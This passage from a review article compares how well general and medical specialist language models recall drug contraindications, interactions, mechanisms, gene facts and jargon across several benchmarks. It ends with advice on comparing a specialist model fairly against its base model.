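Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this gap and the models' scores is a correlation. The developers of Qwen2.5 have not released its training text, so outside researchers cannot count how often it contains each fact. Two results fit the explanation. The three kinds of fact rank in the same order by accuracy as by their presence in Wikipedia, with off-label uses in the middle. Qwen2.5-14B was also much more accurate on indications that appear in the drug's Wikipedia article (84.2%) than on those that don't (42.9%).

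However, presence in Wikipedia can account for very little of the gap in this test. Qwen2.5-14B got 40.0% right on the 40 contraindications that appear in the drug's article and 26.2% right on the other 560. If 101 contraindications had appeared in the articles, the same number as for indications, and the model's accuracy in each group had stayed the same, its score on contraindications would have risen from 27.2% to only 28.5%. That is still more than 21 points below its score on indications.

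How often a fact occurs in the training text may matter more than whether one article contains it. Rayeed and colleagues point out that an article usually opens with what the drug treats, while a contraindication tends to appear once, in a long list of warnings. Vague mentions do not seem to help. In *CLADE*, Rayeed and colleagues sorted the same 1,800 facts by what the article contains. Qwen2.5-7B did no better when the article mentioned only the disease's broader family, such as "diabetes" for type 1 diabetes, than when it mentioned neither the disease nor its family. Researchers could test whether frequency matters more by using OLMo 2, because its training data is public and they can count the facts in it directly.

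An indication may also be easier to guess than a contraindication. A model that does not know a drug could still infer from a name ending in "-cillin" that it treats an infection, and use that to choose among five unrelated diseases. Names give fewer hints about who must avoid a drug. Guessing from names should help less when the wrong options are similar to the right one, but the gap persisted in that harder test, so guessing explains at most part of it.

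Another problem is that PrimeKG's contraindications include precautions as well as strict prohibitions. Of the sentences in Wikipedia and the FDA labels that mentioned these contraindications, annotators classed only 10% to 11% as prohibitions and more than 80% as warnings, for example that the painkiller ketorolac raises the risk of a heart attack. Only 2.6% of the contraindications appear in the "Contraindications" section of the FDA label. Yet the closed-book test uses the opening "must not be given to patients who have", which fits badly with the recorded answers that are really precautions. This may lower the scores a little. It also means that we cannot use the test to measure how well a model knows the strict prohibitions on a label, which are the facts a prescriber needs most.

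### Drugs and psychiatric disorders

The weakness on contraindications also turns up in larger models. In *MHGraphBench*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2. They chose 42 psychiatric disorders in PrimeKG, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and kept the facts linked directly to them by any of seven relations. A program turned the resulting 4,621 triples into nine sets of multiple-choice questions.

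Three of the sets show the range of difficulty. In entity typing, the model classifies a name as a disease, a drug, a gene or protein, a symptom or an environmental exposure. In fact checking, it answers yes or no when asked whether a triple is in the graph. In relation prediction, it receives a drug and a disorder and chooses between indication, contraindication, off-label use and none of these.

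| Model | Entity typing | Fact checking | Relation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.1% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.5% | 64.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.5% | 58.4% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 45.3% | 23.5% |
| Med42-8B (specialist) | 25.0% | 50.3% | 28.0% |
| BioMistral-7B (specialist) | 29.2% | 49.9% | 21.0% |
| Meditron-7B (specialist) | 20.3% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
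| OpenBioLLM-8B (specialist) | 16.6% | 50.3% | 23.7% |
| Same answer every time | 71.8% | 50.0% | at least 48% |

The last row follows from Liu and colleagues' published counts. Of the 1,847 names in the entity questions, 1,326 are genes or proteins, so a program that always answered "gene or protein" would be right on 71.8%. There are 1,634 relation questions, but the graph has only 844 triples that connect a drug to a disorder. Unless some triples occur in more than one question, "none" is the right answer to at least 790 questions, or 48%.

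The GPT models could therefore tell a drug from a disease almost perfectly, which is not surprising, but GPT-5.2's 58.6% on the relation between them is at most about ten points better than answering "none" every time. Comparing that score with the 25% expected from a four-way guess makes it look much better than it is. Averages also obscure the weak results on relations. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 70.3%, across eight of the nine sets (the excluded set had only seven questions), but that average includes both its 97.6% on entity typing and its 55.0% on relations.

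Liu and colleagues also grouped the questions by relation. The 15 models averaged 59.1% on questions about indications and 35.8% on questions about contraindications, the lowest average of the seven relations. GPT-4o scored 81.9% and 41.8%. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest score on indications (83.9%) but scored only 30.3% on contraindications. A model that tends to call any link between a drug and a disorder a treatment would show this pattern, so the high score on indications is weak evidence of knowledge. Anxiety disorder, which came up most often, was among the harder disorders, averaging 40.1% compared with 57.1% for major depressive disorder.

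Some of the "errors" are probably correct answers. A "none" question uses a drug and a disorder with no link in the extracted graph, and no expert checked whether they are linked in practice. Psychiatrists often prescribe drugs off-label, and the graph contains only 54 off-label uses for all 42 disorders. Liu and colleagues say their benchmark measures agreement with part of PrimeKG and warn against reading it as a measure of clinical safety.

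The specialist models, which had been trained further on medical text, scored about as well as guessing on fact checking and relation prediction. Their scores on entity typing were too low for a lack of knowledge to explain, since blind guessing would score about 20%. The general model Llama 3.1 8B also scored below this, at 8.4%. For these models, the program read off which option letter had the highest probability, and small models can favour certain letters whatever the options contain. The specialist models' results therefore reflect this answer format more than their knowledge of psychiatry.

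Two other pairs of question sets tested whether a short text helps the model answer. The questions start from a drug's link to one disorder and that disorder's link to a second, and the model must determine how the drug relates to the second. In one version it answers yes or no to a proposed relation, and in the other it picks the relation from four options. Liu and colleagues then added snippets from PrimeKG's descriptions of the drug and both disorders, with words such as "contraindication" blanked out.

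The snippets raised GPT-4.1's score on the yes-or-no questions from 57.6% to 71.4% but lowered its score on picking the relation from 64.0% to 61.5%. GPT-5.2 improved from 50.2% to 61.1% on the yes-or-no questions and from 65.6% to 67.6% on picking the relation. Qwen2.5-32B gained almost 11 points on the yes-or-no questions and lost almost 9 on picking the relation. The snippets were general descriptions cut to 220 characters per field, so they often lacked the fact in question, and a model could take a statement about one disorder as evidence about the other.

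### How drugs work

A drug's mechanism of action is a chain of facts. The antibiotic ceftriaxone, for example, kills bacteria by lowering the activity of a protein they need to build their cell walls. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025) uses DrugMechDB, a database in which curators have drawn such chains for 4,664 pairs of drug and disease, each running from the drug through proteins and biological processes to the disease.

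Mohan and Karaletsos first had GPT-4o write out the mechanisms for 1,000 of these pairs from memory, with five worked examples in the prompt to fix the format. It returned a mechanism, correct or not, for 85% of the pairs. When they compared the chains with the database, 37% of the intermediate steps matched, although about 90% of the links they could compare ran in the right direction. Part of the mismatch comes from differences in detail, because one source may list each protein in a pathway and another may name only the pathway. When the prompt also contained the proteins or processes next to the disease in the recorded chain, the share of matching steps rose to 51%, which suggests that GPT-4o had learned several versions of the mechanisms and had to pick one.

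The same test included 1,000 drug-disease pairs that should have no mechanism, half of them contraindications from PrimeKG and half with no recorded link. GPT-4o correctly returned nothing for 98% of them. It evidently does not invent a treatment for every pair, but this result is not evidence that it can identify contraindications. It only had to detect that the drug does not treat the disease, which it could do without distinguishing a contraindicated drug from an irrelevant one.

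A second experiment separated remembering a mechanism from reasoning about it. Mohan and Karaletsos invented changes to known mechanisms and asked the model what would follow. In one case, the patients' abnormal response to ceftriaxone means that the drug increases the activity of the bacterial protein it normally suppresses. The model had to conclude that the drug would no longer work or would do harm. The prompt supplied the normal mechanism in half of the conditions, and the model had to recall it in the rest.

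| Model | From memory | With the mechanism supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 63% | 92% |
| o3 | 71% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 94% |

Since the questions were the same, the difference of 17 to 29 points comes from what the models failed to recall or apply unprompted. Qwen3-4B did well with only 4 billion parameters, which suggests that training in step-by-step reasoning matters as much as size here.

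The largest differences came from changes in the middle of a chain, where the prompt names neither the drug's own target nor its connection to the altered link. When such a link stopped working entirely, the models recognised that the drug would fail in 15% to 28% of cases from memory and in 84% to 96% with the mechanism supplied. The scores from memory understate the models' accuracy. The models' most common reply was that the drug would still partly work through other routes, and Mohan and Karaletsos confirmed by web search at least one case where the database had left out such a route. When they accepted "partly blocked" as correct, the scores from memory rose to between 64% and 85%. The true figure lies between the strict and lenient scores because some of these replies were wrong, as when o4-mini argued that ceftriaxone might still work at a higher dose even though it now had the opposite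 effect.

### Which drugs interact

A drug interaction is a fact about a pair of drugs. For example, one drug may block the enzyme that breaks down the other, so that the other builds up in the blood. There are an enormous number of possible pairs, and many have probably never appeared together in a sentence. In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from DrugBank, a drug database, with 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 recorded interactions. They mainly wanted to know whether models can predict interactions for unfamiliar drugs, but one condition is a plain closed-book test.

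In that condition the prompt contained only the two drugs' names, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether they have a clinically significant interaction. Half of the pairs had a recorded interaction, and the rest were random pairs without one. Liang and colleagues tested eleven general models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

The eleven models were scored by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen interacting pair a higher probability of "Yes" than a randomly chosen pair without a recorded interaction. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. Scores ranged from 0.488 (Llama 3.2 1B) to 0.563 (Qwen2.5-7B), with an average of 0.52.

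Six of the models answered "No" to almost every interacting pair, and the other five answered "Yes" to almost all of them. Qwen2.5-7B had a recall of 100% because it always answered "Yes", a score that would look excellent in a table that left out the AUC. A tester who reports recall on interactions also has to report precision, because a model that always answers "Yes" has the same recall as one that knows every interaction.

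The question does not quite match the database. DrugBank records an interaction for 31% of the roughly 1.8 million possible pairs among 1,900 drugs, and few doctors would call that many combinations clinically significant. The mismatch could explain why some models answered "No" so often, but not an AUC near 0.5, because a model that had learned the serious interactions would still have ranked those pairs above most of the others. Some of the pairs without a recorded interaction may also interact.

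Fine-tuning on interaction data improved performance. After training on recorded pairs with only the drug names in the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B reached an AUC of 0.98 on new pairs in which both drugs had appeared in the training pairs, and 0.81 when only one had. The drop suggests that much of the gain came from the training pairs, which supplied knowledge the model had lacked. Researchers also disagreed about whether OptiPrompt's tuned prompts drew out facts already stored in BERT or added facts from the training data.

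Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o (AUC 0.710) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.751), but with each drug's known targets, enzymes and transporters in the prompt. These scores therefore reflect the models' ability to infer interactions from such facts rather than recall them from memory. GPT-4o identified 67% of the interactions, and 66% of its positive answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified only 27%, but 89% of its positive answers were right.

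### Genes and symptoms

There are far more genes than drugs, and researchers have closely studied only a small share of genes. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, compiled records on more than 190,000 human genes, generated over 540,000 questions from them and tested 27 general and specialist models on a sample of 2,710. Many of the records have names beginning with "LOC", which are used for predicted genes that have no standard name yet. Few papers mention these genes, so comparing them with the others shows how much a model's performance depends on how well known a gene is.

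Questions about a gene's full name or synonyms form a separate group, because a model can often guess the answers from the letters of the gene's symbol. Bio-LM may have guessed in a similar way when it added "gene" to "DICER1". Questions about a gene's function are a better test of knowledge. When a question has several recorded answers, such as all the proteins related to a gene, Huang and colleagues score the reply by the share of those answers it contains. BioLAMA and MedLAMA gave full credit for one correct answer.

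When the databases hold no value for a gene, the correct answer is "no right answer", and any other reply counts as an invention. This usefully tests whether a model can report that a fact is missing. However, these databases may omit true facts, as UMLS does, and a true answer would then count as an invention.

In early trials, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy varied markedly with how much a gene had been studied. Models often invented descriptions for genes with sparse records and gave incomplete answers to questions with several correct items. In the full evaluation, models differed widely in performance and still had trouble describing gene functions faithfully and completely.

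*MHGraphBench* includes nearly 3,000 fact-checking questions on genes linked to psychiatric disorders, with yes and no equally often correct. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 65.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both at 62.9%. After correction for guessing, GPT-5-mini's score falls to about a third. The four specialist models scored between 49.5% and 50.1%, which is chance level. GPT-5.2's reported score of 46.0% is best set aside because it is inconsistent with its total of 63.4% on the fact-checking set. Gene questions make up about three quarters of that set, so the total would be below 63.4% even if GPT-5.2 had answered all the other questions correctly.

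The evidence on symptoms is much thinner, because the same benchmark has only 93 questions on them. A score therefore has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Nearly all the questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of them right. Qwen2.5-32B scored highest with 61.3%, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 scored 57% to 59%. With 15 models tested, one could easily reach 61% by luck, so these results don't show whether current models answer questions about psychiatric symptoms better than chance. BioLAMA and MedLAMA have far more questions about symptoms and findings, but the published scores on them are for BERT-style models from 2021.

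### Picking an answer and writing one

Nearly all of these tests gave the model a set of answers to choose from. Chatbot users don't usually supply options, and accuracy drops sharply without them, as it did in Nananukul and Kejriwal's exam tests.

*HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) used only written answers. An infectious disease physician helped develop and validate the questions. Eleven cover basic facts, such as how doctors diagnose HIV. Another ten come from the first part of the US licensing exam, and 21 come from the later parts, whose questions describe a patient in detail. The team removed the options from the exam questions and put every question to seven general and three specialist models, five times each. GPT-4o then compared each reply with a reference answer and graded it from 1 to 5 on comprehension, reasoning, knowledge recall, bias and possible harm.

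Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on most of these measures, and the models had less trouble with recalling knowledge than with reasoning and comprehension. All ten models except Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on the detailed cases than on the basic facts. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 2.1 out of 5 for knowledge and wrongly stated that patients should take HIV drugs less often as the amount of virus in their blood rises. A test of 42 questions on a well-studied disease is weak evidence of how models would do on rarer diseases, and a grade out of 5 cannot be converted into a share of facts known.

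The team also repeated the grading without the reference answers. Every model's score rose, by 0.73 points on average, so GPT-4o apparently missed errors that it would have caught with the correct answers. Written answers are closer to real use than multiple choice, but grading them with a language model still requires a trusted source of correct answers.

Qwen2.5-14B recognised about 9% of PrimeKG's contraindications in the multiple-choice test by Rayeed and colleagues, and it would presumably produce even fewer without options to choose from. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did better in the psychiatric test, but that was also multiple-choice. Neither *LABEL* nor *MHGraphBench* measured how many of a drug's contraindications a model can list when a prescriber asks for all of them.

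## Comparing specialist models with general ones

BERT, a general model, gets far more general facts right than medical ones. Those scores come from two different tests, so differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Models trained on medical text get more medical facts right than BERT does on the same questions, which makes this comparison a better measure of what medical training adds.

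### Why BERT does so much worse on medical facts

The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of LAMA's general facts. Kalo and Fichtel quote this figure from the original study. Sung and colleagues tested the smaller version on BioLAMA's medical facts, and its first answer was right for 0.86% of questions with written prompts and 2.76% with OptiPrompt. The general score is about 38 times the medical score with written prompts. Model size explains little of this gap, because Zhong and colleagues found that the smaller BERT got about 30% of LAMA right.

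Unlike BioLAMA, LAMA includes questions that contain their own answer, which make up 12.81% of the total. If BERT got all of these right, its score on the rest of LAMA would be (32.3 − 12.8)/(100 − 12.8), or 22.4%. These questions therefore explain at most ten points of the gap.

Answer length matters more. LAMA's answers are all single word pieces, while BioLAMA's average 4.52 pieces. In Jiang and colleagues' test of general facts, multilingual BERT was about four times as accurate on single-piece answers as on longer ones. Dividing BERT's 22.4% by four suggests it might score roughly 5.6% on general facts with long answers and no leaks. It scored 0.86% on BioLAMA, less than a sixth of that.

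By this estimate, the design of the tests accounts for a roughly sixfold drop, and everything else, mainly the rarity of the facts, accounts for another of about the same size. The split is rough, partly because single-piece names tend to be common ones, such as countries and large cities, so the effect of length includes some effect of rarity. BioLAMA's answers are also longer than those in Jiang and colleagues' test, which average 3.07 pieces, and some of its prompts fit their relations badly. But BioLAMA's scoring is more lenient than LAMA's, because it accepts any recorded answer instead of only one.

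Models also answer questions about general facts less accurately when a test goes beyond the famous ones. Kalo and Fichtel gave the same generative models questions from LAMA and from KAMEL, whose answers include small villages and numbers. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 52.90% on LAMA and 17.62% on KAMEL. Generative models don't fill in blanks, so the number of blanks cannot explain the drop.

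The most direct evidence for rarity comes from BioBERT, which has the same design, size and vocabulary as BERT but was trained further on medical papers. With the same written prompts, BioBERT's Acc@1 on BioLAMA was 1.75%, compared with 0.86% for BERT.

### BERT-style models on the same medical questions

Sung and colleagues compared BERT with two specialist models and kept the way of filling the blanks the same. These are the averages over BioLAMA's three sources:

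| Model | Written prompts (Acc@1 / Acc@5) | OptiPrompt (Acc@1 / Acc@5) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 / 3.08 | 2.76 / 6.25 |
| BioBERT | 1.75 / 6.09 | 4.70 / 11.98 |
| Bio-LM | 5.72 / 14.03 | 7.28 / 18.51 |

Bio-LM came first and BERT last with both kinds of prompt, but this order did not hold within every source. On the CTD facts with OptiPrompt, Bio-LM had the lowest Acc@1 of the three models but the highest Acc@5. Sung and colleagues did not test SciBERT, so their results do not show where it would rank.

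Meng and colleagues tested more models on MedLAMA with Contrastive-Probe, which compares vectors instead of filling in blanks. MedLAMA's hard subset leaves out questions that share words with their answers.

| Model | Main source of its knowledge | Acc@1 | Acc@10 | Acc@10, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | 1.95 | 6.96 | 3.27 |
| ClinicalBERT | hospital notes | 1.83 | 8.64 | 5.45 |
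| BioBERT | medical papers | 3.28 | 15.46 | 12.59 |
| SciBERT | scientific papers | 3.64 | 18.11 | 14.64 |
| BlueBERT | medical abstracts | 4.87 | 19.87 | 18.18 |
| PubMedBERT | medical abstracts only | 5.71 | 24.31 | 21.74 |
| CoderBERT | PubMedBERT plus UMLS | 8.00 | 26.41 | 22.69 |
| SapBERT | PubMedBERT plus UMLS synonyms | 7.80 | 30.41 | 26.09 |

Every specialist model beat BERT at Acc@10. PubMedBERT's score was 3.5 times BERT's on the full set and 6.6 times on the hard subset, so its advantage does not come from matching words in the question. The order of some adjacent models in the table, such as SciBERT and BioBERT, is less certain because scores vary from run to run. At Acc@1, the scores of ClinicalBERT and BERT are too close to tell which model is better.

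BlueBERT did best on the relation between a disease and the normal tissue it arises from, while PubMedBERT did best on the relation between a protein and the gene that encodes it. Meng and colleagues suspected that these different strengths reflect the text each model was trained on.

Rankings also depend on how the models are questioned. When Meng and colleagues ran Contrastive-Probe on BioLAMA's Wikidata facts, PubMedBERT had the highest Acc@5 at 35.14%, followed by BlueBERT at 25.97% and Bio-LM at 18.74%. On the CTD facts, BioBERT had the best Acc@1 of three models with OptiPrompt and the worst of four with Contrastive-Probe. Blank filling does not work on PubMedBERT, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the model that did best on the Wikidata facts.

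### Recognising a disease from different kinds of evidence

Alghanmi and colleagues built DisKnE (Disease Knowledge Evaluation) to test whether models differ in the kind of disease knowledge they have. From two public collections of sentence pairs, they selected pairs in which the first sentence describes a patient and the second correctly names the patient's disease. For example, the first sentence might say that a patient takes Mucinex and Robitussin, two cough and cold medicines, and the second that the patient has sinus disease. They sorted the pairs by the knowledge needed to infer the disease from the description. There were 112 pairs about symptoms, 60 about treatments, 116 about tests and 70 about procedures. Another 259 required only terminology, such as knowing that a UTI is a urinary tract infection.

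For each pair, they made false versions by replacing the disease with each of the ten most similar diseases in the collection, leaving out broader and narrower forms of the true one. They also cut the second sentence down to the disease's name, because its wording had contained clues to the answer. The models then had to decide whether each disease fitted its description.

The models need some training to do this task, but that training could also teach them medicine. To prevent this, Alghanmi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each disease and removed every training pair that mentioned the disease under test. Each copy could learn how the task works but had to rely on its existing knowledge of that disease.

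The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. A program that always accepts the disease has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/11, which gives an F1 of about 17. The averages below count every disease equally.

| Description of the patient | BERT | BioBERT | ClinicalBERT | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 46 | 42 | 47 | 43 |
| Treatments | 58 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Tests | 36 | 37 | 38 | 42 |
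| Procedures | 46 | 44 | 49 | 62 |
| Same disease in other words | 70 | 73 | 73 | 72 |

The best model varied by category. BERT was competitive with the specialist models on symptoms, and when common diseases counted for more, it led with 51 against their 47 to 49. Alghanmi and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because Wikipedia articles focus on symptoms, while research papers cover treatments, tests and procedures more. SciBERT, which was trained on full papers, led on tests and procedures.

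Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. SciBERT's 13-point lead over ClinicalBERT on procedures is the clearest exception, but it falls to about 6 points without peripheral vascular disease, on which SciBERT scored 78 and the others scored 0. Medical training hardly helped with terminology, where BERT was within 3 points of the best model.

Specialist models look better when the test is easier. Alghanmi and colleagues repeated the experiment with false diseases drawn at random. On treatments, BioBERT's score rose from 61 to 70, while BERT's stayed at about 55. This suggests that BioBERT learned broad associations in training, which are enough to rule out an unrelated disease but often fail to separate two similar ones.

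### What the training text, the vocabulary and synonyms add

The effect of the training text is the easiest to isolate because BioBERT differs from BERT only in its further training. BioBERT's Acc@10 on MedLAMA was more than twice BERT's. The kind of medical text also matters, as ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes, scored much lower than BioBERT. This is probably because hospital notes describe individual patients and rarely contain general facts.

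A masked language model may learn less than it could even from suitable text. He, Zhu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Infusing Disease Knowledge into BERT for Health Question Answering* that BERT's training hides words at random, so it may never hide the name of the disease that a passage describes. The name is also often missing from the passage. The researchers collected 14,617 passages from Wikipedia's articles on diseases, each from a section on one aspect such as diagnosis or treatment, and found that only 51.4% mentioned both the disease and the aspect.

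Their remedy was to put a question such as "What is the diagnosis of COVID-19?" in front of each passage, hide the aspect ("diagnosis") and the disease ("COVID-19"), and train the model to restore them. BioBERT's accuracy at choosing answers to consumers' health questions rose from 68.29% to 72.09%, and nearly all the other models they tried also improved. Models only had to pick a good passage, which is easier than recalling a fact, but the gain came from a better way of training on a small amount of text.

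The role of vocabulary is harder to establish. Sung and colleagues thought that Bio-LM might owe its lead over BioBERT to its medical vocabulary, which leaves fewer blanks to fill. But Bio-LM also has a later design and started from random settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate vocabulary. On MedLAMA, BlueBERT scored slightly higher than SciBERT, although BlueBERT started from BERT and kept its vocabulary while SciBERT has its own. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, researchers would need to train one model twice on the same text with different vocabularies and then test both on fact recall. Beltagy and colleagues did this training with SciBERT, but they measured the small gain on other tasks.

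SapBERT is PubMedBERT trained further to give similar vectors to names that UMLS lists as synonyms. Its Acc@10 on MedLAMA was 6 points higher than PubMedBERT's, although synonyms do not specify which drug treats which disease. Contrastive-Probe compares vectors, so making synonyms' vectors more similar could raise the score even if SapBERT holds no more facts than PubMedBERT. CoderBERT's result needs more caution, because its developers also trained it on relations from UMLS, the database that supplied MedLAMA's answers.

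### Generative specialist models against their base models

In all these tests the general model was BERT, which was trained on little medical text. Later general models train on much larger collections that include a lot of medical text, so further medical training can add less. Most generative specialist models start from one of these general models, called the base model, and continue its training on medical text or medical questions.

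*Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş et al., 2024) compared 12 specialist models with their base models on six tasks that use clinical text or patients' questions. Eleven did worse than their base model on at least one task, and four did worse on every task. Gains on medical exams, taken from earlier reports, did not carry over to these tasks. The table gives the change in points from each base model to its specialist version.

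| Specialist model | Base model | Exam questions | Tasks with short texts | Tasks with long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | +3.6 | −4.6 | not tested |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Med42-8B | Llama 3 8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-70B | Llama 3 70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |

Most of the gains were in models built on Llama 2 or the first Mistral 7B, which were weaker to begin with. Only one specialist model improved on all six tasks, a version of BioMistral-7B made by merging the parameters of several models. The next general release of Mistral 7B scored higher than that model on all six.

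These tasks mainly test reading and summarising, so a lower score does not show that a model has forgotten medical facts. Assigning diagnosis codes to a hospital summary comes closest to testing recall, since the model has to know the code for each disease. The share of Meditron3-8B's codes that actually exist was 49 percentage points lower than its base model's. Some of the weakest models counted upwards from one code to the next.

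Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, found the same pattern on published case challenges from two medical journals, which they chose because the specialist models had probably not trained on them. The large models performed about equally on cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, where the specialist OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% and the general Llama 3 70B scored 65%. Among the small models, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 64.3% for Llama 3 8B. The specialist models also made things up more often. The two studies share researchers and some of their tests, so they are not fully independent.

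Further medical training more likely damaged Llama 3 8B's ability to follow instructions than erased half of its medical knowledge. Dada and colleagues noted that specialist models often ignored the required format or repeated the same words endlessly. Such damage would also fit OpenBioLLM-8B's below-chance score on entity typing in *MHGraphBench*.

The same model did very well on drug classes when the question format was simple. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a drug class and two compounds, and counted the option letter with the higher probability as each model's answer. In one question, the choices for a vasoconstrictor were ergotamine and araldite, which is a glue.

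| Model | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | specialist | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 90% |
| BioMistral-7B | specialist | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | general | 86% |
| BioGPT | specialist | 60% |

Guessing would score 50%, so BioGPT, an older and smaller model trained only on medical abstracts, showed little knowledge. The other four models are hard to rank because their scores are close. Every score is a multiple of 2%, as it would be in a 50-question test, where OpenBioLLM's lead over Llama 3.1 would be one question. Comparing these two models also doesn't isolate the effect of specialist training, because OpenBioLLM-8B was built from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Khwaja and colleagues found that the two models represent drug classes internally in much the same way, which fits the small difference in their scores.

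### Medical jargon

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, did compare a matched pair, Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical, which is the same model trained further on medical text. The first test had 1,495 questions, each asking for the UMLS definition of a term from a hospital note, with four similar definitions as wrong options. The second had 2,990 questions asking whether a word in a note was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

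On the first test, Llama 3.1 picked the right definition 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this result shows at most that medical training did not help. On the second test, where guessing would score 50%, Llama 3.1 scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

On the second test, UltraMedical missed 368 questions that Llama 3.1 got right, and in 367 of them it had called an ordinary word jargon. Llama 3.1 missed 197 that UltraMedical got right, nearly all because it had taken real jargon for ordinary words. Medical training had made UltraMedical more likely to call a word jargon. On both tests, the probabilities UltraMedical gave its answers also overstated its accuracy by more than Llama 3.1's did, so a user would find it harder to know when to trust it.

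Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal component of the two models contributed to the right answers. Largely the same components mattered most for definitions in both. UltraMedical relied more heavily on a few components that push it towards the answer "jargon", and when Keng and Sun adjusted the weights of the components, it caught up with Llama 3.1. In this case, the extra training seems to have changed how the model used its medical knowledge more than how much it knew. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so the same may not hold for others.

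### Health questions answered from memory

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested three matched pairs on yes-or-no questions such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The models answered first from memory and then with a web document that supported either the right or the wrong answer. The table also gives their scores on MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions.

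| Model | MedQA | From memory | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6% | 38.3% | 28.6% | 26.0% |
| BioMed-Llama 1B (specialist) | 37.4% | 33.8% | 48.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (specialist) | 61.8% | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3% | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Meditron3-8B (specialist) | 63.0% | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |

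When the models answered from memory, only Meditron3-8B was clearly more accurate than its base model, by 4.5 points. But the right answer is "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model can gain accuracy by saying "no" more often. When Zhang and colleagues gave "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, the lead shrank to 0.7 points. The 920 cases also come from only 81 different questions, so a handful of questions can move the total by several points.

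The effect of specialist training on MedQA scores depended on the base model. Meditron3 training raised Llama 3.1's score by almost 3 points and lowered Qwen2.5's by about as much. The specialist models had a larger advantage, 11 to 21 points, when the prompt contained a correct document. This advantage is in reading, so testers who want to measure what a model has memorized should keep it separate from the closed-book score.

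### What a fair comparison needs

Evaluators should compare a specialist model with the exact general model its developers started from. If the base models differ, any difference in score may come from their general training. The two models should also have the same number of parameters, because size alone has a large effect on scores. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), the general model Qwen3 averaged 48.7% on medical question sets with 0.6 billion parameters and 68.6% with 4 billion.

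Jeong, Garg and colleagues showed in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) that testers can greatly overstate the benefit of medical training if they choose the best prompt for the specialist model and reuse it for the general one, or if they compare raw accuracies without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), they selected the best prompt and worked examples for each model separately, and most of the specialist language models failed to beat their base models consistently.

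The specialist and general models should answer in the same format. If one of them cannot follow it, the test does not measure that model's knowledge. A sensible check is to give each model a few very easy questions first. If a model fails those, its other scores in that format are weak evidence of its knowledge. A specialist model trained on exam questions also has an advantage on exams that may not extend to other facts.

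Finally, the two models have answered the same questions, and a fair test should use that. McNemar's test ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. It looks only at the number that the first model alone got right, *b*, and the number that the second alone got right, *c*:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the models were equally good, *b* and *c* would be about the same, and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

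### Gemma 3 against MedGemma

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) met most of these conditions. It compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, which Google made by training Gemma 3 further on medical data. Each model answered all 1,273 MedQA test questions with and without retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The design can therefore measure the effects of medical training and added text separately.

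Everything else stayed the same, including model size, the compression that let the models run on ordinary computers, the instructions and the scoring. Each model answered every question three times, and Buskila counted the majority answer. The program added at most three passages, taken from explanations attached to a different set of exam questions.

| | Question only | With retrieved passages | Change |
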